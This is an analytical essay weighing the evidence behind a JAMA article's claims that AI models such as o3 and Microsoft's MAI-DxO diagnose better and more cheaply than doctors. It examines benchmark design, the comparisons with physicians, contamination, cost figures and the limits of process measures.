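Ranji writes that doctors have learned from decades of this work that better process scores don't necessarily mean better care. Some process measures are strongly linked to outcomes, but others spread widely on weak evidence. Process measures also tend to miss trust, communication and unintended harm. A well-known example, which Ranji doesn't cite, comes from the 2000s, when Medicare published how often American hospitals gave pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The four-hour target encouraged hospitals to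 give antibiotics to some people who turned out not to have pneumonia. Officials later relaxed the target, then dropped it.

Most of the evidence in the JAMA article concerns the process of care rather than patient outcomes. That includes o3's 60% on complex cases, because a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to something useful. A correct diagnosis of appendicitis usually leads to an operation that works, but naming a rare disease that has no treatment may only spare the patient more tests. An AI's lead in diagnosis could therefore matter a great deal for some patients and very little for others.

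Ranji cites a recent randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure. The AI advised clinicians rather than replacing them, so the result is at least as much a problem for Wachter's argument as for the JAMA article's.

The cardiologist Eric Topol, who has written widely about AI in medicine, seems to have made a related objection. According to the same reader's comment under Prasad's post, he said that none of the studies took place in real-world medicine. This is literally wrong, because the 461 online visits and the insulin trial involved real patients. But it is true of much of the evidence, which, as Ranji notes, comes from simulated patients.

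The study of 461 visits is a reasonable answer to Topol but doesn't meet Ranji's standard, because its researchers compared the quality of the recommendations, a process measure, rather than how well the patients recovered. By that standard, the claim that AI alone gives better care is still unproven, and so is Wachter's claim that doctors with AI give the best care. Until there are results on patients' recovery, most health systems will probably keep doctors in charge by default. That is easier to defend where patients can readily see a good doctor than where they can't see one at all.

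Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure patients' health, their experience, safety and unintended consequences. Such trials would capture some of the work doctors do beyond their listed tasks, but they might have to be very large. Suppose that 2% of patients under ordinary care are seriously harmed by a wrong or late diagnosis, and that AI alone would halve that rate. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The JAMA article's most disputed claim compares AI alone with doctors who have the same AI, where the gap is likely to be smaller. If the rates were 2% and 1.8%, the trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group, and newer models would probably have replaced the one being tested before the trial finished.

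For some conditions, researchers could get a useful answer sooner. Lowering high blood pressure is known to prevent strokes, so a trial could compare patients' blood pressure after a few months. Researchers would learn much more about patients' health from that than from a score for following guidelines, and they would need far fewer people than in a trial that counted strokes.

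## Diagnosing complex cases: 60% against 15.9%

The most widely quoted comparison in the JAMA article is that o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of complex cases, against 15.9% for doctors. Both figures are genuine, but they come from separate experiments that different teams ran about two years apart. The doctors scored 15.9% from memory and 24.3% once they could use a search engine and their usual reference works. A fairer comparison is therefore 60% against about 24%, which is still a very large gap.

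### Where each number comes from

Both experiments used CPCs from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each conference, an expert who usually had no part in the patient's care receives a written account of the case and reasons toward a diagnosis in front of colleagues. The *New England Journal of Medicine* then publishes the case, the expert's reasoning and the confirmed diagnosis.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, turned this series into CPC-Bench, a set of ten tests for AI models. For the diagnosis test, they took the 377 cases from January 2015 to February 2025 that included a discussion of the differential. They gave each model the text of the case and asked for ten ranked diagnoses. The correct one came first on o3's list in 60% of cases and appeared somewhere on it in 84%. (Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO used similar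 cases but made the system order its own tests.)

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. The researchers checked its marking against doctors' verdicts on 1,467 earlier lists, and the two agreed 86% of the time. If every disagreement were a wrong answer marked right, o3's true score would be about 46%. Some errors probably went the other way, so the true figure is likely closer to 60%.

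The 15.9% comes from a Google experiment. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same score as the JAMA article, with the same number of doctors and cases. The researchers recruited 20 American internal medicine physicians with a median of nine years' experience. Each doctor worked on about 30 of the 302 cases, and each case went to two doctors, who saw the scans and laboratory tables as well as the text. The doctors first listed three to ten diagnoses without books or the internet, and the 15.9% is their score on that attempt. On the second attempt, one of the two doctors could search the internet and consult references, and the other could also use an early version of AMIE.

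Nineteen specialists who had read the full reports, including the answers, then marked the lists without knowing who had written them. Only one specialist marked each case. Google's team also had a language model mark the lists. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 15.9% comes from the specialists' marking or the model's, but the two gave similar results.

In the first version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues compare o3 with the 24% that doctors scored when they could search. Comparing o3 with the 15.9% instead uses the lower of the two available figures for the doctors. Doctors in a clinic can look things up, and the JAMA article is about the care that patients would actually get, which favors using the 24%. There is some case for the 15.9%, since o3 has in effect read much of the reference literature in training and the doctors' first attempt shows what they know without looking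 anything up.

### What chance and the choice of cases can explain

With 377 cases, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way on o3's 60%, about four on the doctors' 15.9%, and about five on the 24.3% they scored when they could search. Errors of that size can't explain gaps of 44 and 36 points. These margins account for chance in which cases were included, but not in which doctors took part. A different group of 20 doctors might have done noticeably better, but a 36-point improvement is very unlikely.

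The two sets of cases also differ. Google's cases run from June 2013 to August 2023, and o3's set can't include the 56 from before 2015. At most about 247 cases are in both sets, which leaves at least 130 that only o3 attempted. If o3 got all 130 of those right, about 96 of its roughly 226 correct answers would be on the 247 shared cases, or 39%. If every correct answer the doctors gave after searching was also on a shared case, they would have about 73 out of 247, or 30%. The AI would still be ahead, even though both assumptions strongly favor the doctors.

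*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview on 143 CPCs published between 2021 and September 2024. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and included it on its list in 78.3%. On 101 cases from Google's experiment, it did better than physicians given the same cases, both on the first diagnosis and on the top ten. Some of the same researchers built CPC-Bench, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but two doctors, rather than an AI, marked the 143 cases.

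In Google's experiment, the AI's lead was much smaller. AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 29.2% of cases, five points more than the doctors using search. Most of today's gap therefore seems to come from improvements in models between 2023 and 2025. Buckley and colleagues found the same trend within CPC-Bench, where the early model GPT-3.5 included the correct diagnosis in its top ten in 44% of cases, compared with 84% for o3. This is good evidence for the JAMA article's claim that models are improving quickly, at least at this task.

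### Why the doctors scored so low

The editors of the CPCs choose unusual cases and include enough clues for a specialist to work out the answer. McDuff and colleagues warn that performance on them "in no way reflects a broader measure of competence" in a doctor's duties. Doctors learn to think of common illnesses first because most patients have common illnesses, and that habit lowers their scores on CPCs. A family doctor who put a rare disease at the top of every list of possible diagnoses might do well on CPCs while sending many healthy people for unnecessary tests. So neither the doctors' 15.9% nor o3's 60% shows how often they would correctly diagnose ordinary patients.

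The doctors may not have tried as hard as they would for a patient. Outside companies recruited them and paid market rates, with no reward for accuracy. Their second attempt, with search, took about seven minutes on average. The experts who speak at the conferences usually have time to prepare, and they do far better. Buckley and colleagues compared the experts' diagnoses with the confirmed answers in 5,673 cases going back to 1923. For cases from the 2000s and 2010s, the experts were right 86% of the time and o3 was right 87% of the time. These figures can't be compared with the 60% because the measure was different. A few experts may also have known the answer beforehand, since the researchers had to exclude cases from another test for that reason.

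So o3 did much better than a general doctor with only a few minutes and about as well as a prepared expert. The comparison with the general doctor is more relevant to most patients, who will never have an expert spend days on their case. The comparison with the expert shows that the cases were within human ability, which a reader who saw only the 15.9% might doubt.

o3 also holds up well when judges look at its reasoning. The same team built a system on top of it, called Dr. CaBot, which searches the medical literature and writes a discussion in the style of the conference experts. Five physicians read its discussions alongside the published ones without knowing which was which. They correctly identified the source in only 16 of 62 trials, and on average they rated CaBot's discussions higher.

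The breakdown by field mostly rules out specialty as the reason for the doctors' low scores. They were internists, and some of the cases came from neurology, pediatrics or psychiatry, but their unaided score on the 159 internal medicine cases was 15.5%, almost the same as their overall average. They scored 6.1% on pediatric cases, though there were only 33 of them.

Internal medicine is a broad field, however, and doctors who specialize in one organ system might do better on cases involving that system. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* tested this with 22 gastroenterologists and 67 hard cases whose main symptoms were in the gut. The gastroenterologists, who could use search engines and other traditional resources, identified 45.5% of the diagnoses that the researchers counted as instructive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from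 Anthropic, identified 76.1%.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The journal has published all of these cases with their solutions, so some may have been in a model's training data. In the 2023 preprint of McDuff and colleagues' paper, Google's team reported searching AMIE's training text for long passages that matched the cases. They found at least one match for 51 of the 302 cases and none for cases from 2022 onward. AMIE's scores on the older and newer cases were similar.

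Outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data, so to check whether a model is remembering published cases, researchers have to compare its results on cases published before and after its training data ends. Buckley and colleagues found that o3 scored similarly on newer cases. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8% of earlier cases and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But those percentages imply only about 34 later cases, so few that researchers could miss even a 20-point advantage from memory.

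Memory may therefore have helped the models somewhat, but even a 20-point boost would not explain their whole lead over the doctors who could search. Brodeur and colleagues also used six case summaries that their owners have kept private so that nobody can memorize them. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors with ordinary resources. With only six cases, the model's estimated lead of 20 points narrowly missed statistical significance.

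### Patients in an emergency department

Private records of ordinary hospital patients better address doubts about both memory and artificial puzzles. Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They took each record as it stood at three points: at triage on arrival, when a nurse or doctor judged how urgent the case was; after an emergency physician's first assessment; and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

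At each point, o1 and two experienced internal medicine physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing whether o1 or a physician had written them. When asked, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often each one's lists included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Information available | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
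|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 identified the illness in 51 patients and the two physicians in 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients, 62 against 60, and was no longer statistically significant. The AI's main advantage therefore seems to have been in suggesting possible diagnoses when there was little information. The gap was also much smaller with ordinary records than with CPCs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a close answer anywhere on a list of five is easier to give than the exact answer in first place, but the lead of 12 to 17 points at triage is probably a better guide to hospital medicine than the lead of 36.

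The test was narrower than some of the coverage implied. The task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis. The hospital had already treated all the patients, including one with lupus described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Nobody acted on o1's answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have changed anyone's care. The two physicians in the comparison were not emergency specialists, and they read the records without seeing the patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the first line of the press release "too optimistic" because it referred to emergency room decisions.

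Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often have to decide where a patient should go and what to do in the next hour before they know what is wrong. For those decisions, thinking of the illnesses that could soon kill the patient matters more than naming the right one. The researchers tested this separately on 18 teaching cases. At triage, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the doctors or the older GPT-4 listed. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the researchers did not analyze which patients o1 misdiagnosed, so its errors could be concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English.

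The researchers became more cautious. They called their December 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the version in *Science* leaves out "superhuman". In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, who worked on both this study and CPC-Bench, says the results show that diagnostic skill holds up with real clinical data, but he does not think the technology can replace doctors. He says the models are good at using information that a physician has selected, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient and calling other people. Wachter makes a similar point about curated facts.

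Patients whom doctors have failed to diagnose for years are a harder test. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* covers 90 such people, most of whom had been ill since early childhood and half of whom had waited more than seven years for their evaluation to finish. One LLM found the diagnosis in 12 cases (13.3%) and another in nine (10.0%), while clinical review found it in five (5.6%). The better model took about five seconds and cost three cents per case, so it would be worth running even if it seldom succeeded. But both models' rates are far below 60%, which suggests that a CPC's well-chosen clues help a lot.

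### The contrary evidence

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence against relying on AI alone. It tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. Each vignette goes from an early differential (a list of possible diagnoses) through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment, and most of its questions require selecting every option that applies. The models usually reached the right final diagnosis, but many failed on the early differential more than 80% of the time.

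This seems to contradict the emergency department result, where o1's lead was largest at the start. Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies marked answers. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, while Brodeur and colleagues asked only whether the right diagnosis, or something close to it, was on the list. Under the stricter rule, a model that judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time will get all eight right only about 17% of the time, so it will fail about 83% of the time. On a more forgiving measure of accuracy, the models Rao and colleagues tested scored between 81% and 90% across all the questions.

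Both ways of marking measure something that matters to patients. A list that includes the right diagnosis can save a life, but one with many wrong diagnoses leads to extra tests, and omitting a serious possibility can be dangerous even if the patient turns out not to have it. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle too early on a single answer. All-or-nothing marking can't establish this, because a list fails whether it is too short or too long.

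The researchers also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web search, so the results show the models' default performance, not their best. They tested no doctors and say the study was not designed to compare AI with people. Doctors might fail just as often under the same rules. The study is a good reason not to let an unsupervised chatbot decide which illnesses to investigate, but it doesn't refute the JAMA article's claim that AI does this better than doctors.

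CPC-Bench offers some independent evidence that early diagnosis is hard for LLMs. Buckley and colleagues also gave o3 the cases one event at a time. After the first event, which might be a patient's symptoms at home months before admission, o3 listed the correct diagnosis in only 27% of cases. By the fifth event, its accuracy had risen by 29 percentage points. Doctors would presumably struggle with so little information too, but nobody has published a comparable score for them.

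*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covers 83 studies, in which AI's average accuracy was 52.1%. Doctors did 9.9 points better, but the uncertainty ran from 2.3 points worse to 22 points better, so they may have had a substantial lead or none. AI was about level with non-expert doctors and 15.8 points behind experts, a statistically significant difference.

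These results are weaker than the number of studies suggests. Only 17 of the 83 studies compared AI with doctors. The reviewers judged 63 of the 83 to be at high risk of bias, often because they used very few cases. Six of the 17 comparisons were in radiology, which the JAMA article leaves out of its claim, and only one was in general medicine.

The JAMA article dismissed the meta-analysis because 80 of its studies tested older models. That count is about right, although some of the models came from companies other than OpenAI. Only three studies tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models in mid-2024. The article could also have noted that the search ended in June 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, so none of the 83 studies tested a reasoning model of the kind behind the 60%. The meta-analysis is therefore poor evidence about o3, but it is fair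 evidence about the AI of 2023 and agrees reasonably well with AMIE's narrow lead at the time.

A second review, *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, found that health professionals were more accurate in 20 of 30 studies. Like Takita and colleagues, its researchers mixed specialties and kinds of task. Counting studies also gives a small experiment on an old model as much weight as a large one on a new model. Together, the two reviews show that AI's lead in diagnosis is recent and may not extend to every field, though neither gives a reason to doubt o3's score on CPCs.

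None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026. The newest were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and the Gemini 3.0 models, which Rao and colleagues tested during 2025. In their study, newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company. Current models would very likely score above 60% on the CPCs, but they have little room to improve on the broader measure, where o3 already had the right diagnosis in its top ten 84% of the time. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that he thinks models have now saturated these benchmarks. Another few points on them would add little to the case for AI working alone, and much less than a trial in which the emergency department's doctors saw the AI's list at triage and researchers followed what happened to the patients.

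## Choosing tests: Microsoft's system and the 19.1% saving

In the experiment where o3 scored 60%, the model received the whole written case at once, so other people had already chosen the questions and tests. The JAMA article treats choosing tests as a separate task. Its figures for Microsoft's MAI-DxO come from an experiment in which the AI and the doctors both started with a few sentences about the case and were charged for further information. MAI-DxO made about four times as many correct diagnoses as the doctors and spent 19.1% less per case.

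Both figures are calculated correctly, but the results depend heavily on the experiment's rules. MAI-DxO was cheaper than the doctors only when it worked to a budget, and Microsoft barred the doctors from looking anything up. *Science* published a new version of the experiment on 22 October 2026, two months after the essay. In that version, some doctors could use reference works, and the AI's lead over them was a little more than two to one.

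### How the test bed works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, built from 304 consecutive CPCs from 2017 to 2025. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests by name or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

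A separate language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as gatekeeper. It has the full case, including the diagnosis, but releases only what a clinician could learn from each question or test. It does not interpret results, and it rejects vague requests, so a doctor who wants a blood count has to order that test rather than "blood work".

In early trials, doctors and models often asked for tests that the published case didn't mention. When the gatekeeper replied that a result was not available, the reply revealed that the line of inquiry would not help and discouraged reasonable alternatives. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without indicating that it was invented.

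This happens often. In a transcript that the researchers published, about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, the gatekeeper invented 10 of its first 18 answers. One was a normal blood level of the antibody IgG4, which counted against the disease at the top of MAI-DxO's list. Because the gatekeeper has the diagnosis, its invented results may point to the correct disease more reliably than real tests, which produce false alarms and borderline values. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. Their review is better evidence against obvious hints than against results that are slightly too clear-cut. But the doctors compared with MAI-DxO used the same gatekeeper, so such results would distort the comparison only if they helped one side more.

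To price each test, a language model matches the order to standard American billing codes, and the prices come from a large American health system's 2023 list. Questions and physical examinations cost $300 per visit, and a visit lasts until the next test order.

Finally, o3 scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. An answer that names the right kind of disease but the wrong cause gets a 3 and fails. o3 was also the model inside the main versions of MAI-DxO, so it was in effect grading its own answers. Physicians checked 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', and disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112. In four of those five, they thought o3 had been too strict, so there is little sign that it favored the AI.

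### Five doctors played by one model

When Microsoft announced MAI-DxO in June 2025, in Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, it described the system as a virtual panel of physicians. A company statement that Medical Economics quoted at the time spoke of "multiple large language models", but in the experiment a single model plays all five members of the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises the probabilities after each finding.
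- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to add much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

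After a structured debate, the panel asks more questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis.

One case in the *Science* paper shows what this is meant to achieve. The Chinese technology publication 字母榜 retells it in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). For several months, a patient had been falling repeatedly, had weak legs and bruised easily. The patient also had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered one test after another and missed the cause, instead attributing the symptoms to a combination of factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's gastric bypass, which can reduce the absorption of nutrients, and to a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy, a vitamin C deficiency, as a possible diagnosis and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it.

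A nerve disorder could explain the falls and the weak legs but not the bleeding gums, and Dr. Challenger's job is to point out symptoms that don't fit. The researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and o3 had sometimes stuck with a first impression in this way. They chose the scurvy case as an illustration, so it can't show how often the panel helps.

### The same model with and without the panel

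The 2025 results give a better idea, because they include o3 both alone and as the model behind MAI-DxO.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | 56 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | 304 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 304 |
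| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | 304 |

The panel improved o3's accuracy only slightly. With a budget, it solved about four more cases out of 304 than o3 did alone, and even without one the improvement was not statistically significant. Only combining several panels produced a clear gain. Nearly all of the lead over the doctors therefore came from the model. Panels helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points. IT之家 reports that the data in the *Science* version also attribute much of the improvement to better underlying models, with Microsoft's panel adding to it.

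The panel made a much bigger difference to cost. On its own, o3 spent more than two and a half times as much as the doctors. With the panel and a budget, it spent 70% less than it had alone and was just as accurate, so most of those tests were evidently unnecessary. In one example from Nori and colleagues, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 pursued a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

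Part of this difference may come from the instructions rather than the debate among five doctors. When o3 worked alone, it was told to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. A sentence asking it to avoid unnecessary tests might have saved some of the money. The results do show that a model can be excellent at diagnosis and still order tests it doesn't need.

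### Where the 19.1% comes from

The saving is the difference between the doctors' average cost and the budgeted system's, as a share of the doctors' cost:

($2,963 − $2,396) ÷ $2,963 = 19.1%

Only the version of MAI-DxO with a budget cost less than the doctors. That version keeps a running total, gets an estimated price for each test before ordering it, and can cancel the order. Without a budget, MAI-DxO cost about 60% more than the doctors. The 19.1% saving therefore compares an AI on a budget with doctors whose testing the researchers did not limit.

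The two averages also cover different cases. The AI's covers all 304 CPCs, while the doctors worked only on the 56 most recent, from 2024 and 2025, which the team had kept aside until it finished designing the system. The newer cases seem to have been more expensive. MAI-DxO without a budget cost $5,084 per case on those 56, about 7% more than on the full set. If the budgeted version's costs rose by the same proportion, it would have spent about $2,570 per case on those 56, and the saving would fall to 13%.

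Another difference probably raised the AI's costs. The doctors made their requests one at a time, while MAI-DxO could order up to three tests together. Ordering one test at a time lets a doctor stop as soon as a result settles the diagnosis. When the researchers limited the version without a budget to one test at a time on the 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. A similar fall for the budgeted version would raise the saving to about 32%.

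These adjustments are rough, since they assume that what happened to one version would happen to the other. They suggest that the budgeted system was cheaper under SDBench's rules, but the experiment isn't precise enough to give the saving to a tenth of a percent. The difference is $567 per case, less than the benchmark charges for two visits, so counting visits slightly differently could change the figure a lot.

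### What the saving leaves out

The 19.1% saving understates the AI's advantage in one respect, because the doctors spent more and were still wrong about four times out of five. Dividing average cost by accuracy gives roughly $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the doctors and $3,000 for the budgeted system. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis would also lead to more tests and perhaps to the wrong treatment, and SDBench doesn't count those later costs.

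The figure is much less useful for estimating what a hospital would save. Prices for the same test vary widely between American hospitals and insurers, and even more between countries. The benchmark also omits the time that doctors spend writing up results, the upkeep of machines and patients' travel. Nori and colleagues call their costs "first-order approximations" but argue that they still allow a fair comparison, because the same prices apply to everyone. That is mostly true, although a different price list would favor whichever side relied less on the tests that became more expensive.

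Harm to patients is missing too. The researchers use money partly as a stand-in for other burdens because invasive tests tend to cost more, but cost only roughly reflects harm. A biopsy can cause bleeding and a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, while some expensive genetic tests need only a blood sample. A system that minimizes spending won't necessarily choose the safest or quickest tests.

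A bigger problem is that everyone in these 304 cases was ill, usually with something unusual. None had a minor complaint that would go away by itself, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there. Much of a family doctor's skill with tests lies in not ordering them for patients who will probably be fine. If MAI-DxO looked for rare diseases in everyone with a headache, its tests could easily cost more than the doctors' tests. The 19.1% saving is evidence about the cost of investigating mysterious illnesses and can't be applied to a clinic's ordinary budget.

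### The doctors who scored 20%

Microsoft recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and test orders to the gatekeeper in a chat window. Each doctor completed an average of 36 of the 56 cases, for a total of 764 diagnoses. On average, they spent just under 12 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. The most accurate doctor got 41% right, which was below GPT-4o's score.

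The doctors worked alone and couldn't use search engines, AI or other online medical sources. The researchers banned these because the cases are online, so a doctor might have found the answer by searching for the symptoms, and because some search engines now display AI-written summaries that could give hints. Both are good reasons if the aim is to measure what doctors know. But, as with Google's 15.9%, the score doesn't reflect that a doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

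Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction was unrealistic. Readers who saw only "four times as accurate" could not tell how much of the gap came from the restriction.

### What changed in *Science*

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians got 22% of the complex cases right without reference material and 36% with textbooks and online references. Microsoft's MAI-DxO got 83% right.

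The doctors' score therefore rose by about 16 percentage points between the two versions, from 19.9% to 36%. In the new version, doctors with references scored about 14 points higher than those without, who scored only two points higher than the doctors in the old version, who also had no references. Allowing references seems to explain nearly all of the increase. Other changes, such as which doctors took part and how the researchers ran the test, explain little, unless the doctors who had references were better diagnosticians to begin with.

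Google's earlier experiment makes this explanation more believable. In that experiment, search and reference works raised the doctors' score by about half. In Microsoft's, the score with references was about two-thirds higher than without them. The effects need not be the same size, because the doctors in Google's experiment had the full case in front of them. But in both experiments, reference works helped a good deal, and the doctors still failed to solve most of the cases.

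Some of the 14 points could have come from doctors who found the original case online, or read an AI-written summary above the search results, instead of diagnosing the case themselves. The researchers worried about both problems in 2025. Unless they prevented them, 36% may slightly overstate how well doctors do with ordinary references.

The AI's accuracy barely changed. It scored 83%, between the 81.9% that a single panel scored with o3 in 2025 and the 85.5% that several panels scored together, although the best results now came from the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The AI went from four times as accurate as the doctors to a little over twice as accurate almost entirely because the doctors could now look things up. The gap is still 47 percentage points, far too large for the remaining flaws in the comparison with generalists to explain.

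The newer AI score calls for slightly more caution because a model from 2026 could have seen many of the 56 held-back cases in training. In 2025, most of those cases were too recent to have been in the models' training data, and MAI-DxO did at least as well on them as on the older ones, so memory can't have contributed much to the earlier result.

The new cost figures don't replace the 19.1%, because they seem to compare the system's cost with that of other AI systems, not doctors. EconoTimes reports that a version designed to save money scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of "comparison systems". *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) also describes a cost between a third and a half of existing systems'. IT之家 reports the same fractions as a comparison with doctors, but it probably misread the announcement. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is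 Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) points out that the costs are again estimates from a simulation.

### More ordinary patients

Microsoft also added emergency department cases to the new version of SDBench in response to the objection that CPCs are too unusual. The cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these cases, and the physicians scored 47%.

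The doctors did better with more typical illnesses, and the gap narrowed from 47 points to 33. That is still much wider than in the earlier test of o1 on 76 emergency patients from the same hospital, where o1 led by 12 to 17 points at triage and by less at admission. The two tests used different models and also gave the doctors different tasks. In the o1 test, the doctors read the patient's record, where they could see an abnormal result without having thought to ask for it, and they could list five diagnoses. In SDBench, they had to request each finding and commit to one answer.

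It is hard to say which format is fairer. Doctors have to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and SDBench measures this better than a finished record does. But they normally do it with the patient in the room, where they can notice that someone is pale or confused before asking anything. A chat window deprives doctors of those cues but doesn't affect the AI, which never had them. Some of the 33 points may therefore be due to the chat format.

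The emergency records also don't solve the problem of false alarms. 박 describes them as data on people admitted through the emergency department, most of whom would have been ill enough to need a hospital bed. Records of the many patients whom emergency doctors examine and send home would better show whether MAI-DxO stops ordering tests when no more are needed.

### The missing specialists

The comparison is still with generalists working alone. According to 박, TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. Nori and colleagues had asked in 2025 whether to compare AI with single physicians or with whole hospital teams, and they thought it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master every field in the CPCs.

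That is a fair explanation of the doctors' low scores, but it makes the scores less useful for deciding whether AI should work alone. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer can do their job without naming it, by quickly sending the patient to an oncologist, but SDBench gives no credit for a good referral. The experts who discussed CPCs at the original conferences were about as accurate as o3 when both had the full case, so a comparison with the right specialists could give very different results, but nobody has published one on SDBench.

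Specialists aren't available to everyone, though. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health work, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply. For a patient in a remote area who would wait months for a specialist, a lone generalist with a search engine is a realistic alternative to AI, so the 36% is the right figure to compare with 83%, but it isn't the right figure for a patient in a large teaching hospital.

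Other researchers can now rerun the AI's side of the experiment. Microsoft has released the code, and the page for the benchmark, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), explains how to test other models. Researchers need training and a data agreement to use the hospital records, and a license from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to use the CPCs. Repeating the doctors' side would be slower and more expensive because it requires recruiting doctors, but a team of specialists could take the same test through the same gatekeeper.

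### The planned hospital study

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations of the same patients. 박 writes that the study covers emergency and hospital patients and that work on it has begun. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft gave no start date.

It will mainly test whether the system can cope when a person answers its questions, instead of a gatekeeper that has the full case and replies in clinical language. Unless the researchers select only difficult patients, it should also include people with minor illnesses and give a first indication of how often MAI-DxO suspects something serious when nothing serious is wrong. When MAI-DxO and a physician disagree, the researchers will have to follow the patient until the diagnosis is clear to find out who was right.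 Measuring agreement with the physician isn't enough, since the physician may be mistaken.

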